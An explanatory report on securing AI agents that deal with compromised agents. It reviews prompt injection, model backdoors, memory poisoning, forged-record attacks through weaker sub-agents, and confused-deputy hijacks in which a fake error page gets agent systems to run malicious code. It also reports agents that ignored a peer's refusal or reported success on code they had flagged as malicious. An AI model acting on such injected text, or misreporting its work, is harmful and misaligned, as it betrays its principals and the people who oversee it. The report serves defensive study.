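# Containing compromised AI agents that interact with securely built agents

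## What is a compromised agent, and how does it reach a secure one?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, memory and messages on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a booking system, reads the result and plans again, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. Firms already use agents to write software, process insurance claims and answer customers. Sometimes a firm's agent deals with another firm's agent, and the first firm has little say in how the second is protected, however carefully it protects its own.

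On 1 May 2026, the security agencies of five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; CISA, 2026). The dangers it lists include those that enter through a system's components, integrations and downstream use. Another firm's agent is one such integration, and it sends more text than most.

### What an attacker can take over

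*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model, a harness (the software that runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions) and a scaffold (the tools, memory and services around it). For security, it helps to divide the agent into five parts, because an attacker attacks each one differently.

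The model, which does the planning, may contain a backdoor if someone tampered with it before the firm downloaded it. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) note in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that attackers have tried to plant such models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and that malware scans at loading time produce many misses and false alarms.

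The model receives the instructions that define its job as text, just as it receives everything else the agent reads. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can therefore put text in a web page, an email or an invoice and have the agent treat it as an instruction. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt, as Reid and colleagues point out, so the agent cannot reliably tell its principal's orders from a stranger's.

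A tampered plug-in may return false results or copy the data that passes through it, but an attacker can also do harm with sound tools. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) notes that anyone who steers a model's decisions can use its tools to download software or change settings without exploiting a flaw in the code. Nguyen and colleagues drew up their list of threats with the help of a language model and had an expert check it, so the list is more a set of possibilities than a record of attacks. This particular threat, however, follows from what an agent is, because an agent uses its tools according to its model's decisions.

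An agent's memory is the notes, summaries and documents it keeps from one task to the next. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, cites a case in which poisoned memory changed an agent's behaviour long after the original interaction, so closing the conversation does not end this kind of compromise.

Credentials are the passwords, tokens and access rights that let the agent into other systems. Agents may reuse, escalate or leak credentials they inherit, according to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. An attacker who steals them can send messages to other agents in the agent's name without tampering with its model.

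A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker controls, by any of these routes. The definition loosely includes stolen credentials, because agents that receive the messages cannot tell whether the attacker or the real agent sent them. A vulnerable agent lacks adequate protections, but it may work as intended for years because nobody attacks it. A guarded agent has strict protections: training to resist manipulation, safety instructions, filters and limited permissions. A guarded agent can still be compromised, since "guarded" describes its defences and not who controls it.

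An agent with a malicious owner is a different case, because nothing has gone wrong inside it and it does what its principal wants. This difference affects how to respond. If an attacker has taken over an honest supplier's agent, calling the supplier may solve the problem, but calling a malicious owner would alert them. OWASP's category of "rogue agents" groups compromised agents with misaligned ones, whose own aims have drifted from their principal's. That grouping is reasonable when a message arrives, since the message may read the same either way, but it is less useful for cleaning up afterwards.

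### A purchasing agent, a sales agent and a payments agent

Suppose a firm runs a guarded purchasing agent, which compares offers, negotiates with suppliers and places orders. Its memory holds the firm's budget and the bids of rival suppliers. It cannot move money, but it can ask the firm's payments agent to pay. One of the suppliers is a small company with a sales agent that issues quotes and invoices. An attacker has compromised the sales agent, perhaps through text in a document it processed. The company is honest and has not noticed. The sales agent still has the right name and account, and a two-year record of uneventful orders.

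This is slightly ahead of current practice. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. But Reid and colleagues report that humans still negotiate for the suppliers, and they call the version with agents on both sides a near-term extension. They also conclude from consultations with industry that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately.

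The agents in the example can affect each other through four kinds of channel. The simplest is a direct message, such as a quote, a question, or a counter-offer.

Agents give more weight to delegated tasks and reports. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task, gives a part to a sub-agent and receives a report back. The purchasing agent does something similar when it asks the sales agent to check stock or the payments agent to pay. Agents that receive such requests tend to assume that someone further up has approved them, which Reid and colleagues list as a separate risk.

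An agent can also reach another through shared files and memory, even when it is not present. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called AI Village, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Reid and colleagues recount that a second agent, told to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. No attacker was involved, so a false belief spreading among agents is, by itself, poor evidence that someone has compromised them.

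Shared platforms such as marketplaces, tool directories and reputation scores connect agents that may never communicate directly. Slides hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, show how common protocols let an agent connect to third parties' agents and tools over the internet. Agents increasingly write those tools too. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools offered through one such protocol, MCP, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

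*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, makes a finer division into six "interfaces". These include the admission of new agents to a system, the votes and other decisions that agents make as a group, and the security checks themselves. The survey's treatment of stored information is the most useful part here, because information in a shared file or memory can bring back the attacker's influence after the original exchange has ended, whereas a message has its effect when it arrives.

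### Inside one organisation and across several

The purchasing agent and the payments agent belong to the same firm. Its security staff set both agents' permissions and can read their logs and switch them off. But the firm does not know which model the supplier's sales agent uses, who can write to that agent's memory, or whether anyone has looked at its logs this year.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules that two agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs everything. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept a shared framework, such as the terms of a marketplace. In "open environments" there is no common authority, and the safest assumption is that any counterparty may be hostile. Once an interaction crosses from one organisation to another, no party can see everything that happened, because each party's logs and monitoring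 stop at its own border. Reversing the interaction also takes more than one party. After the supplier has shipped the goods or received the data, the buyer has to rely on cooperation, a contract or a court.

Ko and colleagues add that such networks lack a shared trust anchor, an authority that all parties accept for verifying identities. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the purchasing example, an attacker compromises an agent in one organisation and inserts plausible falsehoods into its output. An agent in a second organisation acts on them, and that organisation cannot trace its strange decision back to the source. Pooling the logs would help, but legal and privacy rules forbid sharing them wholesale. They conclude that the field should pause large-scale deployment until it has security mechanisms for these problems. Their position paper is limited support for such a broad recommendation,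 because it argues from plausible attacks and does not measure how often they succeed.

There are very few measurements of security in networks that cross organisations. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the set of agents was fixed from the start. The other two let agents create more agents, to a limited extent and under a single administrator. Defences that worked in experiments have therefore nearly always been tested among agents that one research team configured, with no new agents joining and no trust expiring. How far these results apply to a buyer and a supplier who have never seen each other's systems is still mostly guesswork.

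A firm's system can also start interacting with an outside agent without the firm deciding that it should. For example, a firm might build a purchasing system to deal with human suppliers, and a supplier might later install an agent to answer the emails. Reid and colleagues warn about this case, in which the system now includes an agent that the firm does not control, but the firm's risk assessment still describes the old arrangement.

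### Four ways a guarded agent can fail

At least four things can go wrong when the purchasing agent deals with the compromised sales agent, so the question "Is the purchasing agent safe?" is too vague to test.

| Failure | What the guarded agent does | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| It believes a false claim | Acts on an untrue statement, or repeats it as fact | Accepts the sales agent's notice that the supplier has a new bank account |
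| It acts beyond its authority | Does something its principal did not permit, or gets another agent to do it | Has the payments agent pay for goods that nobody at the firm approved |
| It leaks data | Gives information to a party with no right to it | Tells the sales agent what a rival supplier bid |
| It passes the compromise on | Carries the attacker's influence to a further agent, where it takes effect | Forwards an attachment that changes how the payments agent behaves |

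"Believes" here describes how an agent behaves and makes no claim about any inner state. The last three failures match the risk families of transitive authorization failure, confidentiality breach and containment failure in the survey by Yang and colleagues. The survey has no separate family for a single agent that accepts one false statement; the nearest family covers decisions that agents reach as a group.

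Each failure can occur without the others. If the purchasing agent believes the notice about the bank account and orders an ordinary payment for goods the firm did want, the firm loses the money even though the agent has stayed within its authority and leaked nothing. The agent can also pass on a compromise without being compromised itself. In an attack that Yang and colleagues trace step by step, outside content travels through trusted agents until it reaches one that can run code or send email. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it, and the violation is visible only to someone who follows the content from end to end.

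Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that uses its permission at the request of an agent that lacks it. The payments agent is the obvious candidate, because it receives the request from an agent it trusts and has no information about the sales agent behind it.

An agent can exceed its authority or leak data with no attacker present, so experiments with an attacker need a baseline without one. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, when the limit is $20,000. Its principal lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through, and the agent closes the deal above the new limit. They also cite tests in which models summarising meetings among several parties disclosed private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions. A 40% leak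 rate with a compromised counterparty therefore shows little unless the experiment also reports the rate with an honest one.

Published figures often don't distinguish between these failures. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and 13 of the 44 evaluations in the survey compute one. They count different events and calculate the rate per agent, per message or per run, so a 60% rate in one study may not be comparable to a 60% rate in another.

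### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page the sales agent reads. A user-level attacker works through an ordinary interface, like an employee who types requests to the purchasing agent. A member attacker controls one or more participating agents. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share: the coordinator, the message router, the common data store, or the monitoring system.

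An attacker who compromises the sales agent gains the member position, which is why that position is central to this subject. The purchasing agent has some reason to be wary of a random web page, but it does business with the sales agent, expects to hear from it and needs its answers to do its job. The sales agent also passes identity checks, because its identity is genuine.

The survey suggests the same. It groups the attacks in the literature into eight recurring paths, and the member position is a typical starting point for seven, though the evidence for two of those is sparse. The eighth is the entry of hostile or deceptively harmless content from outside. Outside content and infrastructure are each a starting point for three of the eight paths, and users for two. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and how the survey grouped it, so they don't show how often each attack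 happens in practice.

The same attack can fit more than one position. If an attacker compromised the sales agent through a document, the attack is external for the supplier but a member attack for the purchasing firm. The attacker's position also doesn't determine what they can do. An attacker who can only influence the wording of the sales agent's messages is much weaker than one who also holds its marketplace login or can edit the order files that both firms use. Two studies of a "malicious member" may therefore be testing quite different attackers.

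## Can a weaker agent's false report mislead a stronger agent?

An attacker can influence an agent without taking it over by leaving a false document where the agent will read it. The agent may then report the contents to other agents in good faith. The risk grows when the agents differ in strength. To save money, a developer may have an orchestrator delegate a search through many files to a sub-agent on a cheaper, weaker model. The orchestrator then makes its decision from the sub-agent's summary, without reading the files itself.

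Wang and Mannby (2026) used two popular coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to test whether this arrangement lets forged documents through. Their study, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, is a workshop paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

### A forged record among genuine ones

Wang and Mannby took 180 facts from invented stories, such as which of two characters designed an agreement, and asked an agent to find each answer in a folder of files. No model could have learned the answers in training. Both names appeared in the text, so a model could not succeed by picking the only name mentioned. The folder held both the genuine record and one or more forgeries that supported the wrong answer.

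Nearly all the forged records had the same two flaws. They bore an earlier date than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked the accession line, a catalogue entry that every genuine record had. They made their case in different ways:

- An amendment notice stated that someone had corrected the earlier record.
- An annotation under a senior archivist's title claimed that people had misread the record.
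- In the repetition forgery, several later documents gave the same false reading.
- The stacked forgery combined these approaches in five documents, in a store of 35 files.
- A clean amendment notice had neither of the two flaws.
- An injected instruction told the automated reader what to do, without posing as a record.

An agent failed if it answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer with it. Wang and Mannby call this a harmful revision.

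In Claude Code, the orchestrator ran on Opus 5 and its sub-agents on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator ran on GPT-5.6-sol and its sub-agents on GPT-5.6-terra. Wang and Mannby changed the products only to make the orchestrator delegate. In Claude Code they removed its file tools, and in Codex they told it to delegate and then checked that it had. They also wrote their own harness of about 200 lines to run controls that the products don't allow.

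On the annotation, the strong models rarely failed when working alone. Opus 5 failed in 1 of 180 runs and GPT-5.6-sol in none. With the cheaper sub-agents, failures rose to 20 in Claude Code and 44 in Codex. Delegation alone doesn't explain the rise. When the sub-agents were as strong as the orchestrator, Claude Code never failed and Codex failed once. When the cheaper sub-agents searched a store without a forgery, neither product failed in 180 runs.

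The table gives the number of failures in each comparison. A dash means that there is no reported figure.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Cheaper model alone | Orchestrator with cheaper sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, amendment notice | 31/180 | – | 128/180 | – |
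| Claude Code, clean amendment notice | 175/180 | – | 173/180 | – |
| Codex, annotation | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Codex, stacked | 99/180 | – | 122/180 | – |
| Codex, amendment notice | 172/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex, clean amendment notice | 180/180 | – | 180/180 | – |
| Codex, repetition | 0/180 | – | 0/180 | – |
| Own harness, stacked | 27/180 | – | 149/180 | – |
| Own harness, repetition | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

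The effect also appeared in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, where orchestrators made no errors in 59 runs when working alone and 32 errors in 60 runs with weaker sub-agents.

The result did not depend on one pair of models. Wang and Mannby tested eight pairs in their own harness. The five pairs with a weaker sub-agent each failed on 92 to 148 of the 180 facts, while the three with an equal sub-agent failed on 1 to 6. Their claim that harm rises steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker is less convincing, because gpt-oss-20b did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, under the same orchestrator.

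In their headline comparison, Wang and Mannby count only two errors in 1,080 runs in which a strong model read the store itself, but that total excludes the forgeries on which strong models did badly. GPT-5.6-sol, reading alone, accepted the amendment notice in 172 of 180 runs and the stacked forgery in 99. When the notice had neither flaw, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times and GPT-5.6-sol every time. It is hard to blame the models for that, since archives do contain genuine corrections and this notice had no visible sign of forgery. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that their effect occurs only when a careful reader would catch the forgery and the actual reader does not. Nobody knows how much of the false information that agents meet in practice fits that description.

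### What the summary leaves out

Claude Code lets an observer read the reports that sub-agents send back, so Wang and Mannby could see what information the orchestrator had. When Opus 5 opened the stacked forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs and accepted the false answer once. Haiku 4.5's summaries mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of 180 runs.

The orchestrator seems more likely to accept the false answer when the summary omits the missing provenance. It accepted the answer in 54 of the 84 runs where the summary left this out (64%), compared with 21 of the 96 where the summary mentioned it (22%). But 22% is still far more than 1 in 180, so the orchestrator gave the warning less weight in a summary than when it found the flaw itself.

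The annotation forgery gives less support to this explanation. Summaries again often dropped the sign of forgery, keeping it in 55 of 180 runs. The orchestrator failed in 4 of those 55 runs (7%) and in 16 of the other 125 (13%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Wang and Mannby also did not control which summaries kept the sign, so Haiku may have left it out for the same facts on which the forgery was most persuasive.

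Wang and Mannby also hypothesize that delegation removes the occasion to check. On the stacked forgery, the Claude Code orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns with tools when it searched the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. In a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search, the attack did not work. The hypothesis is plausible, but the turn counts are weak evidence for it, because when the Claude Code orchestrator delegated, the experimenters had also removed its ability to check. The decisive experiment, which they have not run, would hold delegation fixed and either force or forbid one look at the original record.

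A separate test without files or tools supports the more general point that access to the original source protects a model. Wang and Mannby had 13 models answer from a source, then took the source away and had another agent contradict them. Haiku 4.5 switched to the wrong answer on 133 of 180 items when the other agent posed as a peer, and on 168 when it posed as an expert. With the source in view, Haiku never switched, even against the strongest attack. Of the other twelve models, only GPT-3.5-turbo switched with the source in view, on 90 items.

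Agents in different firms normally have no access to the original. The purchasing agent from the earlier example cannot open the supplier's stock records and has to rely on what the sales agent reports. Wang and Mannby had to force this condition on Claude Code, but it fits trade between companies rather well. Their test is too mild in one respect, because the sub-agent, Haiku, was honest. It still left out the sign of forgery in almost half its summaries, but an attacker who controlled the sub-agent would leave it out every time.

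Planted claims can also spread this way on the public web. Deep-research systems split a question among several agents, which search the web and combine what they find into a report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated adding a short promotional remark to a page that anyone can edit. A remark of as few as 13 words on one page reached the agents in 57–76% of runs on a topic, and 38–51% of the finished reports cited it. The remark contained no instructions for the agents and looked like something a member of the public had written. Zhang and colleagues altered search results in a test environment and did not compare weak readers with strong ones. Their results therefore support the claim that agents pass on planted statements, but not that the weaker agent is the cause.

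### The same text from a sub-agent and from a peer

Whether an agent adopts a false report depends partly on how the report arrives. Wang and Mannby delivered the same forged report, character for character, either as a sub-agent's result or as a message from a peer. The receiving agents adopted the false answer in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when a sub-agent delivered it and in 18 of 39 (46%) when a peer did. The peer figure is rough because there were so few cases, but its 95% confidence interval, about 32% to 61%, is still clearly below 85%. Two models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, rejected the false report every time a peer sent it but adopted it from a sub-agent.

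One likely reason is that a harness returns a sub-agent's report in the same form as file contents or program output, and an agent could not work if it distrusted all such results. A message from a peer, by contrast, looks more like an opinion.

Wang and Mannby didn't test that explanation, but a comparison of 18 models fits it. Each model faced a forged document in one condition and a peer's bare assertion in another, and the models that resisted one tended to accept the other. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol always followed the forged document and never followed the peer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the document in 9% of cases and the peer in 43%. But Llama-3.3-70B mostly resisted both (5% and 13%), and Mistral-Large-3 gave in to both about equally (46% and 41%). The exchanges were also simulated, and the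 experimenters altered the evidence after the model had answered. The 100% rates for following the forged document therefore don't contradict the good results of strong models in the file store, where the genuine record remained available.

If a purchasing agent resists another agent's arguments in a test, the purchasing firm learns little about how the purchasing agent would treat a forged delivery note. And if the firm connects the supplier's sales agent as a tool, the sales agent's answers may arrive as tool output, which agents trust more than messages from other agents.

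The name on a report can also matter. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one with a harmful goal and three that served the user. Swapping the labels for which model family each sub-agent belonged to nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful response. In the paper's printed examples, however, the set of models changed along with the label, so they cannot show the effect of the label alone. When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrators still acted on the harmful response in 72.0% of cases on average. The 72.0% does not measure harm, since an orchestrator on Kimi-K2.6 acted on the harmful response in every contradicted case but had one of the lowest harm scores of the 16 systems tested.

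### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that it is. Their annotation results fit this fairly well, since Haiku 4.5 alone failed on 22 facts and Claude Code with Haiku failed on 20, while GPT-5.6-terra alone failed on 58 and Codex with it failed on 44. The claim is also well supported when an agent has only a single report. In a simulated chain, agents that saw only a misled worker's conclusion repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials.

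The stacked forgery is an exception. Haiku alone failed on 136 of the 180 facts, but the system that relied on Haiku failed on 75. The orchestrator rejected the false answer in 75 of the 96 runs in which Haiku's summary mentioned the missing provenance, so it probably corrected some of Haiku's errors. But it may not account for the whole difference, because Haiku's task also changed. On its own, Haiku chose between two names, whereas as a sub-agent it summarised what the store contained, which may be easier to get right. Wang and Mannby could give Haiku the same instructions in both roles only in their own harness.

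With the stacked forgery, the system failed on 42% of the facts that Haiku had failed when tested alone (57 of 136) and 41% of those Haiku had got right (18 of 44), so Haiku's own failures did not predict which facts the system would get wrong. Some of this mismatch is noise, since repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time. A weak reader seems to raise the system's error rate, but testing that reader alone won't closely predict that rate or predict the system's errors on particular facts.

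It is also unclear how often products use a weaker reader. Wang and Mannby say that each product starts the cheaper sub-agent by default, but the companies' documentation doesn't support this. According to Anthropic, a user-defined sub-agent in Claude Code runs on the model of the conversation that started it, unless someone sets another. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* guide, Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks for them, and custom ones inherit the parent's model unless the user chooses another. If those settings applied, the relevant results would be those for equal sub-agents, 0/180 and 1/180. However, either company may have changed its defaults since the experiment, and both give users reasons to override them. Anthropic recommends cheaper models to control costs, and some of OpenAI's example configurations assign smaller models to searching code and documentation.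 Claude can also choose a cheaper model itself when it starts a sub-agent.

These results concern belief in a false claim and should not be generalized to other failures. Agents resisted the explicit injected instruction in every setting where Wang and Mannby tried it. Separate experiments test whether a trusted agent can pass on a request for action.

The weakest-agent claim holds up less well when several agents answer the same question and each has some evidence of its own. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three copies of a model debate a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage. On a commonsense test, a single misinformed agent caused about a quarter of the accuracy loss that three caused. The other agents adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. The system did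 better than its worst member because the other two outnumbered it. Debate added little, since with one misinformed agent it was never significantly better than a majority vote among agents that hadn't talked to each other, and on moral questions it was worse.

Adding a different honest model may also help. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran debates among three Llama-3.1-70B agents on hard mathematics problems. Among problems that every honest agent had initially solved, at least one honest agent ended up wrong in 13.6% of cases without an adversary and in 30.8% when one agent argued for a wrong answer. The latter figure fell to 6.1% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest agents. Some of that improvement is probably an effect of the measure, since the new agent is one of the two honest agents it covers. The same model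 could also do damage. In a panel with no other adversary, the honest agents' final accuracy was 71% when gpt-oss-120b was honest and 22% when it was hostile.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when there was no attacker and stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers in order to agree. In experiments for *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), two of the stronger models corrected a wrong group consensus more often than a weaker one did, but still failed in most cases. They succeeded 34.4% and 30.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the weaker model.

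Weak agents can also limit a mixed team through lack of competence, even when nobody attacks the system. In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a weak agent got a wrong answer because it could not use a strong agent's good advice.

### Weak links between equally strong agents

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the system's design. In their main experiments, every agent ran on GPT-4o, so no agent was weaker than another. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs from three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangGraph and OpenAI Agents). Three designs had an orchestrator, and in the other two the agents handed work to one another. The designs also differed in how much of a task an agent received at once, whether planning was a separate step,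 and where the plan appeared in the model's input.

The attack was a harmful request, or a harmless one with a harmful instruction added, rather than a false report. Arora and colleagues tested whether any agent in the system would refuse, using four existing sets of tasks that covered harmful code, misuse of websites, misuse of tools and injected instructions. They measured how far each harmful task got, from immediate refusal to completion. They also had another model, GPT-4.1, identify which agent had refused and whether the rest of the system had respected the refusal.

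Systems built from identical models but designed differently produced widely varying results. The single agent completed 62.5% of the harmful code tasks, while the multi-agent designs completed between 24.5% and 83.7%. On tool misuse, the single agent completed 57.3% of tasks, the designs with an orchestrator completed between 19% and 29%, and one design without an orchestrator completed 65.9%. This variation suggests that a system's safety doesn't depend only on its weakest model.

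Small differences in this study are not very reliable. The tool misuse outcomes for the OpenAI design with an orchestrator add up to 113% rather than 100%. The study also reports better results on website tasks for designs without an orchestrator, but the figure for LangGraph's design with an orchestrator is 16.8%, which falls between the 15.9% and 17.6% for the designs without one.

The explanation for the larger differences is more convincing. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives its web agent one small step at a time, such as opening a page or clicking a button, and the web agent cannot see the overall task. One task was to create a forum for attacking an actor. Magentic-One's web agent carried out the steps, but LangGraph's web agent, which received the whole task, refused.

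In both studies, important information is lost when one agent hands work to another. Signs of forgery in Wang and Mannby's file store never reached the orchestrator, and the web agent in Magentic-One never learned the purpose of its task. Both studies also suggest that testing a single model reveals little about a system that contains it. They disagree about where the weakness lies. Wang and Mannby found almost no harm between equally strong agents, while Arora and colleagues found a great deal, probably because a stronger sub-agent can spot a forged record but cannot object to a purpose it hasn't been told.

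Extra agents also gave some systems another chance to refuse. When Arora and colleagues ran Magentic-One on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, its planner stopped none of the tool-misuse tasks, but sub-agents on the same model stopped 82% of them. The sub-agents stopped fewer than 1% of the harmful code tasks.

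## Can a trusted peer make a guarded agent misuse its authority?

A confused deputy is an agent tricked into using its authority for an attacker, for example by spending money or running code when the attacker has no right to do either. This usually does more damage than believing a lie, which an agent may only repeat. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) traces the term to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

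Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. It kept usage statistics in the same folder as the billing file, so it had permission to write there. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler, which nobody had tampered with, overwrote the file. The computer checked whether the compiler could write to the folder, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

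### From the supplier's message to the payment

Suppose the compromised sales agent sends the purchasing agent an invoice for goods that nobody ordered, with a note that a real order cannot ship until the firm pays. The purchasing agent's job is to keep orders moving, and it is permitted to ask the payments agent to pay. It writes a short request with the invoice number, the amount and the supplier's account.

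The payments agent receives that request as newly written text from another of the firm's agents, in the usual format. It can confirm that the purchasing agent sent the request and may ask for payments, and that the amount is under the limit. But nothing in the request shows that the idea of paying came from the supplier, or that nobody at the firm approved the purchase.

Both of the firm's agents act as deputies here. The purchasing agent lends the sales agent its standing inside the firm, and the payments agent lends its bank access. Training the payments agent to resist manipulation would do little, because the request it receives contains no manipulation.

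Yang and colleagues point out that a summary or a translation can lose the origin in the same way. Protocols can make this loss more likely. Under A2A, a widely supported standard for passing tasks between agents, agents share only the context that the receiver needs, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. The newsletter's example is a customer-support agent that hands a case to a billing agent with authority to issue refunds. Sharing little protects the sender's data, but unless the origin counts as needed context, the billing agent can't tell whether the refund began with a customer's complaint or with a sentence an attacker planted in the account history.

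### A system that acts although its models refuse

Triedman and colleagues tested this kind of attack on three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three methods of choosing which agent acts next, for five set-ups in all. The attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user innocently asked the system to read, and did not control any of the agents.

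The page showed a fake error message implying that the system needed its code-running agent to get at the content. The agent reading the page reported this to the orchestrator as its own account of what had happened. The orchestrator, whose job includes working around errors, then had the code-running agent run the attacker's program, which would have given the attacker remote control of the computer.

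The table compares this with a direct request from the user to do the same harm. The direct-request rates are averages across the set-ups, and the last column gives the lowest and highest.

| Model | Refused a direct request | Ran the code on a direct request | Ran the code after reading the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
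| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

The evidence that a trusted peer can make a guarded agent misuse its authority comes from the OpenAI models. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in more than half of the runs that began with the web page. The Gemini models never refused the direct request, so their results can't show whether the attack gets around a refusal.

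Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45–64% for this attack, but the AutoGen averages seem to have been swapped with those for another version, in which the malicious content was in a local file. Their figures for the individual models average 67%, 70% and 77% for the three AutoGen set-ups, higher than the 58%, 64% and 58% in the paper. Other versions of the attack worked less often. In AutoGen the average fell to around 20% when a single page carried the whole attack, and in MetaGPT the local file succeeded only 3% of the time. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

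Users who asked outright for malicious code gave no innocent reason for the request, but in the hijacked runs the code-running agent received the instruction from its own orchestrator, as one step in reading a file for the user. Triedman and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the status reports and error messages that agents use to decide what to do next, which the models cannot reliably distinguish from the content they are reading.

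An agent's refusal also did not bind the other agents. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. An orchestrator that tries another approach whenever a step fails may well treat a refusal as a failed step.

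These runs don't show that trust between agents was the cause, because the direct request and the hijacking attack differed in wording and apparent purpose as well as in who delivered the instruction. A cleaner test would send an identical message once from the user and once from the orchestrator.

Weaker sub-agents made matters worse with the forged records in Wang and Mannby's experiments, but their effect was mixed in Triedman and colleagues' tests. When Triedman and colleagues kept GPT-4o as Crew AI's orchestrator and replaced its GPT-4o sub-agents with GPT-4o-mini, the rate of data theft through a local file rose from 37% to 65%, but the rate at which a malicious web page got its code run fell from 62% to 30%.

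The security firm Trail of Bits followed up in July 2025 with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, which demonstrates the same class of attack. The demonstrations show developers how an attacker can redirect work between agents, but they don't measure how often the attack succeeds.

Triedman and colleagues tested no dedicated defences, but they list candidates from research on prompt injection, including marking off untrusted text, checking each tool call against the user's task, and training models to rank instructions by their source. They warn that such defences might also block the flexibility that makes these systems useful. Their results do count against two protections that a firm might already rely on, the models' own refusals and a sealed container. A container keeps an attacker off the rest of the computer but doesn't protect the data that the agents need inside it.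 When the researchers designed the malicious content to obtain the user's personal data instead of control of the computer, Crew AI, with GPT-4o in every role, sent the data to the attacker in 37% of runs with a local file and 27% with a web page.

### What the 82.4% counts

People who write about agent security often repeat that requests from fellow agents succeed 82.4% of the time, compared with about 41% for direct prompt injection. The numbers come from an earlier version of a paper by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), *The Dark Side of LLMs*, and they count models, not attempts. Of 17 models, 14 installed malware at least once when another agent asked, and 7 did so when the instruction came directly. (Another table in the same version counts 6.)

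In the latest version, Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models and tried six malicious prompts on each model by each route. They counted a model as "vulnerable" if a single prompt succeeded. Almost every model was vulnerable by this measure, which gave models more chances to fail.

| How the instruction reached the model | Vulnerable models, earlier version | Vulnerable models, latest version |
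|---|---|---|
| Directly | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| In a document the agent retrieved | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

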